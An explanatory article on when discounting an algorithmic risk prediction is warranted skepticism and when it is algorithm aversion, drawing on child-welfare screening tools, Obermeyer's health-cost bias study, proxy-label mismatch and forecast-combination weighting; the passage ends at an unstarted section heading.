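# Warranted and unwarranted skepticism toward algorithmic predictions, and why experiments struggle to separate them

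## When is it reasonable to discount a prediction?

An algorithmic prediction is a forecast that a statistical model computes from data about a case, such as the chance that a patient will return to hospital within a month or that a defendant will miss a court date. Hospitals, courts and public agencies commonly give these forecasts to a person who makes the decision and can use or ignore them. People often discount a prediction, meaning that they give it less weight than the model's measured accuracy seems to deserve. Discounting is warranted skepticism when it matches the evidence the person had about how useful the prediction is for the outcome they care about, and algorithm aversion when it goes further than that evidence supports. Both can produce the same decision, which makes them hard to tell apart.

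### A screener and a score

When a teacher or relative reports suspected child maltreatment to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener records the allegation, looks up public records on the family and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a predictive model the county has used since 2016. According to *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), the tool returns a score from 1 to 20, with higher scores meaning a higher risk that the child will be placed outside the home. The screener then recommends investigating the report or closing it, and a supervisor decides. At 18 or above, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor who wants to close the case must go through an override process. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024)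 describes the score as guidance that leaves screeners and supervisors discretion.

An override is a final decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation, whether or not a form is required. Suppose the score is 19, but the screener wants to close the case because the allegation is thin (a child has twice come to school without a coat) and she thinks the father's old conviction has pushed the score up. Real workers use similar reasoning. In an interview about the Allegheny tool, reported in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), one worker says that somebody's imprisonment ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today."

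She may well be right. The father may have moved out or stayed out of trouble for a decade, and the call contains details that no database holds. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, a field experiment on a similar tool, point out that the caller's present concerns often influence an investigation more than family history alone.

But a screener who would dismiss any computer-generated number could say the same thing. A phone call is weak support for a claim as strong as "nothing to do with". If old convictions did help predict which children later left home, a screener who gives them no weight is ignoring useful information. The file would show a score of 19 and a closed case whether or not the screener's skepticism was warranted.

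Asking the screener would help only somewhat. Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors, and found that their reliance on the tool depended on what they knew about the family beyond the data, how they rated the tool's abilities against their own, pressure from the organization, and their sense that the tool was predicting something other than what they were trying to decide. Knowledge of the family is a good reason to depart from a score, but screeners who trust their own judgment over the tool's may simply be vain. A screener can act on all of these factors during a single call.

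### What the model learns to predict

To build a model like this, developers collect old cases for which they know both what was on file at the time and what happened afterwards. The recorded outcome of each case is its label. A fitting procedure searches for the way of combining the facts on file that best predicts the labels, and the developers check the result on cases they held back. The model then combines the facts about new families in the same way to predict their outcomes.

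*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the version that Allegheny first deployed. Its developers trained two models on the county's referral records from April 2010 to July 2014. One predicted the probability that a child would be placed outside the home, and the other predicted the probability that someone would phone in a new report about the child. The system sorted these probabilities into twenty bands and displayed the highest score across both models and all the children in the report.

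The screener wants to know whether the child is in danger, which neither of those outcomes quite captures and the county's data doesn't record. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls the outcome the decision-maker cares about the target of interest, Y\*, which is often impossible to observe directly. The proxy label, Y, is the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict instead. Examples in the paper include the cost of medical care as a proxy for medical need, re-arrest for recidivism, and supervisors' reviews for job performance. Any systematic or random difference between Y and Y\* is target mismatch, which can come from poor measurement or from the way earlier decisions shaped the records.

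When somebody reports that a model is accurate, they normally mean that it predicts Y accurately. Developers can check predicted placements against actual placements, but for danger they have nothing to compare the prediction with. Guerdan and colleagues conclude that strong performance on held-out data does not establish that the predictions are valid for Y\*. A screener might therefore accept every accuracy figure the county publishes and still have a reason to give the score less than full weight.

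An override is all or nothing, which makes it a crude measure of how much someone discounted. Experimenters often ask for numbers instead. A participant gives a first estimate, sees the advice, and gives a final estimate. The weight on advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final one moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

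Suppose the screener first estimates a 10 percent chance of placement, the tool predicts 35 percent, and she settles on 15 percent. She has moved 5 points out of a possible 25, so her weight on advice is 0.2. It would be 0 if she had ignored the tool and 1 if she had adopted its figure. Whether 0.2 is too low depends on how good her first estimate and the tool are, and the measure doesn't account for either.

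### Why discounting looked like a mistake

Psychologists had reasons to suspect that people discount algorithmic predictions too much long before anyone trained models on county databases. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison between human judgment and mechanical prediction back to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 parolees in Illinois. For each man, he counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and number of previous offenses, were favorable. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and markedly worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable fraction of the cases undecided.

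In a 1943 study by Sarbin, the humans had a larger information advantage. College counselors predicted freshmen's grades using aptitude tests, school records, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview. The equation used only one aptitude score and the high school record. The counselors were about as accurate as the equation for female students and less accurate for male students.

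Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about 20 studies comparing clinical prediction, in which a person combines the facts in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines them. In every study, the rule did at least as well as the person. Dawes, Faust and Meehl brought the argument to a wider scientific audience in *Science* in 1989. In 1996, Grove and Meehl reported on 136 studies in areas including medical diagnosis, job training, parole and business failure. Counting only differences large enough to matter in practice (about the gap between 50 and 60 percent correct), 64 studies favored the rule, 64 were roughly even and 8 favored the person.

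That tally is hard to dismiss for two reasons. In most of the studies, the humans had all the information the rule used plus more, and the rule never had more information than the humans. The 8 exceptions also did not cluster in any field or profession. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where clinicians do better, and they attributed the exceptions to a combination of sampling error and the clinicians' extra information.

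When a person and a rule make the same yes-or-no prediction, they are right or wrong together. So if the rule has been more accurate overall, it has been right in most of the cases where they disagreed. A person who trusted their own judgment would have overridden the rule in those cases. An override is therefore more likely to be wrong than right if nothing else is known about it.

To be counted in the clinical-statistical comparisons, a study had to check both the human and the statistical predictions against a measurable criterion, such as grades or parole violations. That comparison is fair when the criterion is what everybody cares about. But if a counselor was really judging who would benefit from college, grades measured something slightly different from what she was predicting. The studies are strong evidence that people are worse than simple rules at predicting the recorded outcome,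 Y. They don't establish how often Y is a good enough stand-in for the outcome people care about, Y\*. A screener who departs from a score because she thinks Y is a poor stand-in is not repeating the error that Meehl documented.

### What counts as algorithm aversion

Researchers have never agreed on one meaning for algorithm aversion. The term goes back to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, whose participants turned away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) summarizes the early usage as people's tendency to prefer human judgment even when the algorithm performs better. To find aversion in this sense, a researcher needs to show that the algorithm performs better on the measured outcome and that people used it too little.

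Some versions add a condition about what people know. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), a study of dishonesty, describes people who reject algorithmic advice even though they know it is more accurate and rejecting it costs them money. This is a much more serious charge. A new screener who hasn't been told how well the tool performs may give it little weight. If the tool is excellent, she is under-using a better algorithm, but it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

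A second family of definitions treats algorithm aversion as an error of judgment. In a 2020 literature review, Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl define it as a biased assessment of an algorithm that shows up in more negative behavior or attitudes toward the algorithm than toward a human agent. Under this definition, low use is a symptom of the bias, so researchers also have to establish the bias itself, which requires some idea of what an unbiased assessment would have been.

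Other researchers compare how people react to human and algorithmic advisers, and treat a preference for the human as a sign of algorithm aversion. In the cleanest version, all participants receive identical advice, but some are told it came from a person and others that it came from an algorithm. A difference between the groups is a source effect. When people follow the advice more readily because they were told it came from an algorithm, the effect is usually called algorithm appreciation.

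These definitions classify some people differently. A screener who gives all advice a weight of 0.2, whether it comes from the tool or a colleague, is averse on the first definition if the tool is better than she is, but not on the third, because she discounts all advice equally. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024), a theoretical paper, models a worker who overrides an algorithm whose signal is more accurate than his own, because following it would make him look less able. He under-uses a better algorithm, but he has not misjudged it, and his behavior is rational given what he wants.

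*Learning to Advise Humans* uses the neutral term "algorithm discretion" for people's patterns of accepting and rejecting recommendations. The term works for describing behavior, but it leaves open whether people are wrong to discount a prediction. The definition given at the start counts discounting as an error only when it goes beyond what the person's evidence supports. Under that definition, the uninformed new screener is not in error. Nor is someone who has good evidence that the proxy is poor, a case that a definition based on measured accuracy cannot excuse.

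### Judging the grounds and not the outcome

If the screener closes the case, what later happens to the child doesn't show whether she was right to discount the prediction. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) covers a second county, Douglas County, Colorado, where a similar tool predicts removal from the home within 24 months. Children with the top score of 20 had a 35 percent chance of removal. A caseworker who predicted "no removal" for all of these children just because she hated computers would be right about 65 percent of the time.

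The better standard is the rational benchmark, the decision that maximizes expected payoff given only the information the person had. In a made-up example, suppose that removal is a fair proxy for danger and that missing a child in danger is four times as bad as investigating a family for nothing. If the probability of danger is p, closing the case has an expected loss of 4p and investigating has an expected loss of 1 − p, so investigating is better whenever p is above 0.2. With a score of 20 and no other information, p is 0.35 and the caseworker should investigate. If a reliable caller then mentions something that lowers p to 0.1, she should close the case. One such case in ten will go badly, but her override is warranted even in those cases.

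The same standard applies to people who follow the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe automation bias, the opposite failing to aversion, in which users follow a recommendation despite available information that would show it is wrong. There are therefore four possible cases, since a person can follow or discount a score, with or without good grounds.

| | Good grounds | Bad grounds |
|---|---|---|
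| **Override** | Warranted skepticism: the caller explains that the relative whose record probably raised the score left the household years ago. | Algorithm aversion: the screener dislikes computer scores and would have set aside any high one. |
| **Follow** | Warranted reliance: the call is vague, and the screener knows that the score has been informative for calls like it. | Automation bias: the call contradicts the score, and the screener never weighs what the caller reported. |

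A decision in any cell can turn out well or badly, but outcomes become informative over many cases because luck averages out. In Allegheny, a technical glitch created an accidental test by causing the system to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it misestimated the risk, which blanket dislike of the tool would not explain. But this pattern describes the workers as a group, so it can't show which cell the screener with her score of 19 belongs in.

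The reasons people give for discounting a prediction don't settle whether discounting it was reasonable, either. Eiermann and colleagues had verbatim transcripts of Douglas County teams discussing 207 reports. When a score diverged from their own view, caseworkers said the tool put too much emphasis on history and lacked context. The researchers found only two instances in which a high score changed a decision, and they saw no principled resistance to the tool. The complaints about history and context could be accurate, but someone who had already made up their mind and needed a reason would say the same things.

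In 2023, Guerdan and colleagues wrote that they knew of no experiment with human participants that had examined how to separate warranted skepticism toward a misaligned model from under-reliance caused by algorithm aversion. A model is misaligned in this sense when its proxy label departs from the target of interest. They worried that organizations without this knowledge may keep pressing experts to rely on flawed models. An agency could also make the reverse mistake and accept every complaint about the proxy from staff who simply dislike the tool. Avoiding both mistakes requires an observation that would differ between screeners who have good reason to doubt the model and screeners who are averse to algorithms.

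## How a model's training target can differ from what people care about

A screener who thinks that placement outside the home is a poor measure of danger has a reason to distrust the Allegheny score, but she needs to know how the labels came about before she can decide what to do with it. If placement tracks danger only loosely, she should rely on the score less. If the county's records miss danger more often in some kinds of family, she should raise the score for those families only. If the records miss danger everywhere, every score is too low, and it would be wrong to ignore the high ones.

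### Where labels come from

Guerdan and colleagues draw the process as a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. X is the information about a case in the database, such as a family's previous referrals, and Z is information only the human has, such as what a caller said on the phone. Both influence the human's decision, D, but the algorithm's prediction depends on X alone. Another arrow runs from the target of interest, Y\*, to the proxy label, Y. Lines also connect X and Z with Y\* and Y, since otherwise nobody could predict them. The direction of these lines varies because a patient's habits can cause an illness, but an illness can also cause the entries in a patient's file.

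Only some tasks have the last arrow, which runs from the decision to Y\* and Y. A treatment can prevent the illness that a model predicts, and a defendant whom a judge keeps in jail can't miss a court date. Guerdan and colleagues call outcomes like these decision-dependent. Decisions don't affect other outcomes, such as the number of jellybeans that people estimated with an algorithm's help in an experiment by Park and colleagues.

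Guerdan and colleagues identify five sources of bias in the training target. One of them, outcome measurement error, can arise whether or not a decision affects the outcome. For example, a model that predicts how toxic readers will find a comment learns from annotators' ratings, which may measure toxicity poorly even though no decision affects them. The other four are intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias and confounding. They arise only when the decision affects the outcome, so they can occur with bail and medical treatment but not in the jellybean task.

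### Errors in the recorded outcome

Outcome measurement error means that the label measures the target badly. In its mildest form, the target equals the label plus random noise unrelated to the case. Predictions of the label are then neither too high nor too low for the target on average. But the target varies more around those predictions than the label does, so checking the model against the label overstates how accurately it predicts the target. This justifies putting somewhat less weight on every prediction.

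The error is class-dependent when its rate differs between positive and negative cases. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives an example from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which wanted an algorithm to flag fraudulent welfare claims. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the department used a label that recorded whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, including an honest mistake.

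Suppose that every fraudulent claim contains an inaccuracy and so does one honest claim in five. Among claims with a 10 percent chance of fraud, 28 percent will contain an inaccuracy: the 10 percent that are fraudulent, plus a fifth of the other 90. An investigator who sees a score of 28 percent should therefore infer a 10 percent chance of fraud. The label is wrong in a known direction, and she can correct for it. She has no reason to distrust the model's ranking, because claims with a higher chance of fraud still get higher scores.

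A single correction for everybody only works if honest mistakes are equally common among all claimants, which seems unlikely. Coston notes that independent investigations found the algorithm's errors varied systematically with age and disability. When the label's errors depend on who the person is, some groups need a different correction from others.

### The health-cost algorithm

Many American health systems run care management programs, which give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programs are expensive, and health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, these tools cover roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The researchers had its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white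 primary care patients at a large academic hospital, along with its inputs, the outcome it was trained to predict and data on the patients' later health. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the program. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, their doctor received the case and considered whether to enroll them.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

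The algorithm treated the two groups about equally when measured against that label. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia among Black patients at a given score.

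The two findings are compatible because the hospital's Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to getting care, such as transport, jobs and child care, and to evidence that Black patients trust doctors less and that doctors perceive them differently. An algorithm that predicts spending accurately will reproduce the spending gap, so better accuracy would not have fixed the problem.

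More data might not have fixed the problem either. A patient's distance from the nearest specialist may help predict spending partly because people who live far away go without care. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) describes earlier work showing that when the label is biased, removing some inputs can improve predictions of the true outcome.

To measure the gap's effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the group above the cutoff rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation overstates what a better label could achieve because it used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was predicting, which would not have been available in advance.

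They tested the effect of the label by training three new models with the same method and data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. For the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest, the table gives their share of each outcome and the proportion who were Black. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Training label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
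|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models perform fairly similarly on the usual measures. The model trained on total costs is slightly better than the health model at finding patients with high avoidable costs. But the proportion of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

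The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed only the model's label, to one combining health and cost, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

The evidence supports correcting the old score for one group, because a Black patient is probably sicker than a white patient with the same score. It gives no reason to doubt that a higher score means more illness within either group. A doctor who gave the score less weight for everyone would do little good, because shrinking every score toward the average leaves the patients in the same order, with the same gap in illness between Black and white patients at each point.

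The hospital's doctors did very little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores, at the same enrollment rates, would have given 18.3 percent, and Obermeyer and colleagues could not distinguish the difference from chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9 percent. Practice site and other administrative factors also affected enrollment, so the figures don't isolate the doctors' judgment. The doctors may also not have known that the score predicted spending, which would have given them less reason to correct it than the researchers had.

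Correcting a model's scores for one group can also leave errors for another. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) revisits the case with two models that differ only in their label. Training on the number of conditions instead of cost again reduced the racial gap substantially. But the cost model overestimated women's number of conditions by 0.73 more than men's, a gap that did not appear in the model trained on conditions. Someone who checked the scores only by race would have missed this gap between women and men. Correcting for race and correcting for sex would move a Black woman's score in opposite directions.

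### When earlier decisions shape the labels

The other four sources of bias arise because people were already making decisions when the training data were collected, and those decisions affected what happened next or what was recorded.

**Intervention effects.** Schools use predictive models to find students who will fail without tutoring. Suppose one group of students would fail 60 percent of the time without a tutor and 20 percent with one. In the past, their school tutored three quarters of them, so 30 percent failed. A second group has a 40 percent chance of failing and has never been tutored. A model trained on these records will score the first group at 30 percent and the second at 40, even though the first group needs tutoring more. Guerdan and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Coston and colleagues that models built this way underestimate risk for high-risk people who would respond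 best to the intervention.

A teacher who knows which students used to get help can correct for this by raising their scores. Giving all the scores less weight would not put the two groups in the right order. The size of the correction depends on how common the tutoring was and how well it worked, and the school may know only how common it was.

**Selective labels.** A judge deciding bail wants to know what a defendant would do if released, but courts only find out for the defendants they release. Jailed defendants have no chance to skip a hearing, so there is no outcome to record. Missing labels are a fairly mild problem by themselves. If judges had released people by tossing a coin, the released defendants would be a fair sample of all defendants, and the missing labels would only make the dataset smaller. Predictions from a smaller dataset are less precise, which warrants giving all of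 them a little less weight.

**Selection bias** is Guerdan and colleagues' term for cases where facts about people influenced the earlier decisions, so that the data contain too many of some kinds of people and too few of others. They cite evidence that models of re-arrest perform worse for groups that courts had previously denied bail. A judge therefore has reason to give the score less weight for a defendant from such a group, though she can't tell from the shortage of cases alone whether the score is too high or too low. The shortage is no reason to doubt scores for defendants like the ones courts usually released.

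Medical records have a similar problem because they cover some patients better than others. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) simulates this uneven coverage using traits that earlier research links to who appears in the records, including age, income, education, housing and insurance. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) simulates a hospital dataset in which older patients are at higher risk but less likely to have a recorded outcome. The simulation keeps the number of recorded outcomes roughly constant while changing whose outcomes are missing. An accuracy figure from such data mostly describes younger patients, so a doctor should be cautious about relying on it when treating an eighty-year-old.

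**Confounding.** Selection bias is easier to correct when judges decide whom to release using only facts in the defendants' files. Released and detained defendants with identical files are then comparable, so statisticians can adjust for differences between the two groups as long as judges released some people with each kind of file. The adjustment fails if judges also used something that isn't in the files and that affects the outcome.

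Suppose half the defendants with the same information in their files have a job to go back to. If all were released, 20 percent of those with a job and 50 percent of those without would be re-arrested, an average of 35 percent. But if judges ask about work and release only the defendants who have a job, the recorded re-arrest rate for the group will be 20 percent. A model trained on those records will predict 20 percent for everyone in the group, which is 30 points too low for a defendant without a job. Guerdan and colleagues note that standard causal methods cannot fully remove this kind of bias.

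A judge who argues that a defendant's score is too low is assuming that earlier judges were good at spotting risk. If they were, it makes sense to raise the score for people they would have detained. If they relied on something unrelated to re-arrest, such as how a defendant was dressed, the score needs no such correction. In jellybean-type tasks, where no past decision affected the outcome, facts that only the person has give the person an advantage without distorting the labels.

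A single tool can have several of these problems. The developers of the Allegheny tool wanted to assess a child's risk before the county intervened. Help from the county may have prevented some placements, which would make the scores of similar families too low. If caseworkers also removed some children who were not in danger, the scores of families like theirs may be too high. A screener who correctly suspects both errors may still not know whether to adjust a particular score up or down.

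### Testing the training target

One check that requires no data is the Oracle Test, which involves imagining an oracle that predicts the proxy label perfectly and asking what concerns remain. Guerdan and colleagues credit the test to Chouldechova and colleagues, who proposed it in a 2018 case study of child maltreatment screening.

The test separates complaints that otherwise sound alike. Caseworkers complained that the model put too much emphasis on a family's history. If a screener cared only about placement, a model that predicted placement perfectly would answer this complaint, because its predictions would be right however it used the history. The objection that some children in danger never enter foster care would still apply. So would the objection to the health-cost algorithm, since a perfect forecast of spending would still understate illness among Black patients.

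But the test depends on what the person doing it knows. A doctor who assumes that sick people get the care they need will find nothing wrong with an oracle that perfectly predicts spending. Even when the test reveals a concern, it doesn't show how large the resulting bias is. It also leaves out the model's ordinary prediction errors, which may matter more in practice than the flaws in the proxy.

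A developer who has data on more than one outcome can use outcome cross-validation, which means training a model to predict one proxy and checking how well it predicts others that experts consider reasonable. Child welfare agencies, for instance, may record whether investigators substantiated the allegation, whether someone reported the family again, whether the child entered foster care and whether the child went to hospital. If a model trained to predict foster care placement also predicts the other outcomes well, placement looks like a better proxy for danger to the child.

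Obermeyer and colleagues did a check of this kind when they compared three labels, and their results show a weakness in it. The model trained on each label also predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well overall. The important difference appeared only when they looked at who was in the highest-risk group.

A model's good performance on several outcomes can also be misleading if the outcomes share a flaw. An agency that watches some families more closely will probably receive more reports about them, substantiate more allegations and place more of their children. A model that predicts how closely the agency watches a family would do well on all three. Hospital admissions are a more useful check because they depend less on the agency. Counts of chronic conditions also have this problem to some degree, because patients need to see a doctor to be diagnosed. Black patients in Obermeyer and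 colleagues' sample had fewer outpatient visits than white patients despite being sicker, so the count may understate the gap in illness between the two groups.

Coston's method looks for evidence that a model is predicting the wrong thing. It uses discriminant validity, the requirement that a measure not capture something it isn't supposed to. A depression questionnaire lacks discriminant validity if its answers reveal anxiety just as well. For an algorithm, a developer names one or more permissible proxies (acceptable stand-ins for the target) and an impermissible proxy, such as race.

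The developer first recalibrates the algorithm's score separately for each outcome, using held-out data to fit a curve that converts the score into a probability. The developer then calculates each person's loss on each outcome, for example the squared difference between the probability and what happened. With one permissible proxy, the developer compares the two losses person by person. With several, the developer ranks each person's losses and checks whether the impermissible outcome tends to rank worst. The null hypothesis is that the algorithm predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as the permissible ones, and the algorithm passes only if the data give strong evidence against that hypothesis.

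Coston tried the method on a model that used test scores and college grades to predict whether law students' first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which it predicted worst among the outcomes for 45.7 percent of people and best for only 2.4 percent. It failed for race, which it predicted best for 91 percent of people. A version designed to make race hard to recover from the model also failed for race.

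The failure for race is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93 percent of people in these data are white. After recalibration, a useless model that gives everyone the same score would assign everyone a 93 percent probability of being white, with an average squared error of about 0.065. It would assign everyone a 50 percent probability of above-median grades, with an error of 0.25. Recalibration does not remove the advantage of predicting an outcome that is nearly the same for everyone, so even this model would seem to predict race better than grades and would fail a test comparing the two.

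A different measure in the same paper supports the concern about race more convincingly. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen person from the other, and it doesn't depend on the groups' sizes. This probability was 0.89 for white and non-white students, and 0.63 for students with above-median and below-median first-year grades.

Coston treats a failed test as inconclusive because the sample may be too small to show a difference. Her second example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score for criminal defendants, with data from Broward County, Florida. She tested whether COMPAS predicted re-arrest within two years better than it predicted being under 25 or being Black. It failed both tests, although the result for race missed the threshold narrowly, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a cutoff of 0.025.

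Passing the test would not have settled much either, because a score can predict re-arrest better than it predicts race even when re-arrest is a poor measure of crime. The method is also poorly suited to finding the problem with the health-cost algorithm, whose scores hardly differed by race, with an average percentile of 52 for Black patients and 50 for white patients. The problem was that patients in one group were sicker than patients in the other group with the same score. And because the COMPAS data cover only defendants who had the chance to reoffend, neither a pass nor a failure would show a judge how the score performs for the people whom courts kept in jail.

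## How much weight a flawed prediction deserves

Some flaws in a training target call for a correction, and others call for giving the prediction less weight. The right weight depends on how accurate the person is, how accurately the model predicts the proxy label, and how much the proxy differs from the target of interest. When these errors are random and independent, a short formula gives the best weight.

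### The best weight on a noisy proxy

In a made-up example, a nurse has to estimate how many hours of home care a patient will need next month, which is the target of interest, Y\*. A model predicts the hours the care agency will bill, Y. The two differ because some of the agency's branches are short of staff and others have staff to spare, and the nurse doesn't know which kind serves this patient.

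The nurse's estimate of the hours the patient needs has a random error with variance H. When errors average zero, the variance is the average squared error, so H = 100 means she is typically about 10 hours off. The model's estimate of billed hours has error variance A, and billed hours differ from needed hours by noise with variance M. Suppose the three errors are independent and the nurse has a flat prior, meaning that before seeing either estimate, she considers no number of hours more likely than another.

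The model's error about the patient's need is its error about billing plus the gap between billing and need. Variances of independent errors add, so this total error has variance A + M. If the nurse puts weight w on the model and 1 − w on her own estimate, the expected squared error of the combination is

(1 − w)²H + w²(A + M)

Raising w shrinks the first term and increases the second. The two effects balance when (1 − w)H = w(A + M), which gives

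w = H / (H + A + M)

This is a special case of a result about combining forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the result to Bates and Granger, who in 1969 chose the weights on two forecasts to minimize the variance of the combined error. If the nurse writes down her own estimate before she sees the model's, w is also her weight on advice.

Suppose H = 100 and A = 25. If billed hours always matched needed hours, M would be 0 and the best weight would be 0.80. With M = 100, the best weight is 0.44. If the nurse's estimate is 40 hours and the model's is 60, she should settle on 56 hours in the first case and about 49 in the second.

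An experimenter who has only the billing records would disagree. Measured against billed hours, the nurse's estimate has error variance H + M = 200 and the model's has 25, so the experimenter would want the model's prediction to get a weight of 200/225, or 0.89. The table gives the expected squared error of several weights when M = 100, measured against billed hours and against the outcome the nurse cares about.

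| Weight on the model | Error on billed hours (Y) | Error on needed hours (Y\*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nurse alone) | 200 | 100 |
| 0.44 | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| 0.80 | 24 | 84 |
| 0.89 | 22.2 | 100 |
| 1 (model alone) | 25 | 125 |

A nurse who made the best possible use of the model would appear to have three times the necessary error. If she followed the experimenter's advice and moved to 0.89, her estimates of need would be no better than if she had never seen the model.

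A weight of 0.89 does exactly as well as ignoring the model in this example because M equals H. Expected error rises equally on either side of the best weight, so doubling the best weight is as bad as giving the model no weight. The experimenter's weight, (H + M) / (H + A + M), is more than double the best weight whenever M is larger than H. Using it then produces more expected error than ignoring the model, however accurately the model predicts the proxy.

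The formula doesn't cover every kind of noise in the records. A model can learn from a patient's postcode that the local branch is short of staff, so its predictions reproduce the resulting gap between billed and needed hours. But if a clerk mistypes hours at random, no model can predict the mistakes. They increase the model's measured error against billed hours without moving its predictions further from the hours needed. If typing errors account for 15 of the error variance of 25 in A, and nothing else separates billing from need, the model's error variance for need is only 10, and its weight should be 0.91 instead of 0.80. Somebody who says "the records are full of mistakes" may therefore have a reason to trust the model more than its measured accuracy suggests.

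### Bias and shared errors

Suppose the nurse learns that patients need, on average, 10 more hours than the agency bills. She should add 10 to the prediction and keep the weight at 0.44, because M measures only the scatter around that average. In the case above, the prediction becomes 70, and she settles on about 53 hours. An experimenter who computes her weight on advice from the original prediction of 60 will get 0.67. If the agency instead bills 20 hours too many on average, the corrected prediction is 40, the same as her own estimate, so she keeps that estimate and her weight on advice is 0, as though she had ignored the model.

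An unknown bias is harder to deal with. The nurse may suspect that all the branches bill too much or too little by the same amount, without knowing the amount or the direction. If her uncertainty about this bias has a variance of 25, the best weight on the model's prediction for a single patient falls only from 0.44 to 0.40. The weight falls much further if she is planning staff for 100 patients and wants their average need. Averaging divides the variance of the random errors by 100, leaving 1 for her estimates and 1.25 for the model's, but the shared bias still adds 25 to the model's variance. The model's total is therefore 26.25, and its best weight is about 0.04.

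That calculation assumes that the nurse has no bias of her own. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) describes an estimate as the sum of the truth, a constant bias and a random error, and notes that averages converge on the truth only if the bias is zero or fairly small. The nurse cannot measure the model's bias by averaging the gap between its estimates and hers, because an average gap of 10 hours could come from her bias or the model's.

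Electricity forecasts show how training on the wrong outcome can bias predictions. European grid operators publish a provisional figure for electricity use quickly and a settled figure later. In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) combined the operators' day-ahead forecasts with automatic corrections in seven zones. The combination improved forecasts of the settled figure in all seven zones when the corrections were trained on settled figures, but in only four when they were trained on provisional ones. The forecasts trained on provisional figures shared a bias that no weighted average with positive weights could remove.

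Errors can also be correlated without being identical. The nurse and the model may both rely on the same out-of-date medical file, for example. If C is the covariance between her error and the model's error about Y\*, the best weight becomes

w = (H − C) / (H + A + M − 2C)

With a correlation of 0.5, the best weight in the example with M = 100 falls from 0.44 to 0.39, and the expected error rises from 55.6 to 82.8. With M = 0, the same correlation raises the best weight from 0.80 to 1, so the nurse's estimate adds nothing. Correlation shifts the best weight toward whichever source is more accurate about Y\*. If the correlation is strong enough, the best weight on the less accurate source is negative, a result that Kim and colleagues take from earlier work on combining forecasts.

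The nurse's estimates may have the same mismatch as the proxy. If she learned what patients "need" by reading old bills, she will underestimate need for the same patients as the model does. If she and the model share the whole mismatch, M, it cancels out when their estimates are compared and gives her no reason to prefer her own. A complaint about the proxy justifies discounting the model only if the person making it has some information about Y\* that the proxy lacks.

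### When the outcome is yes or no

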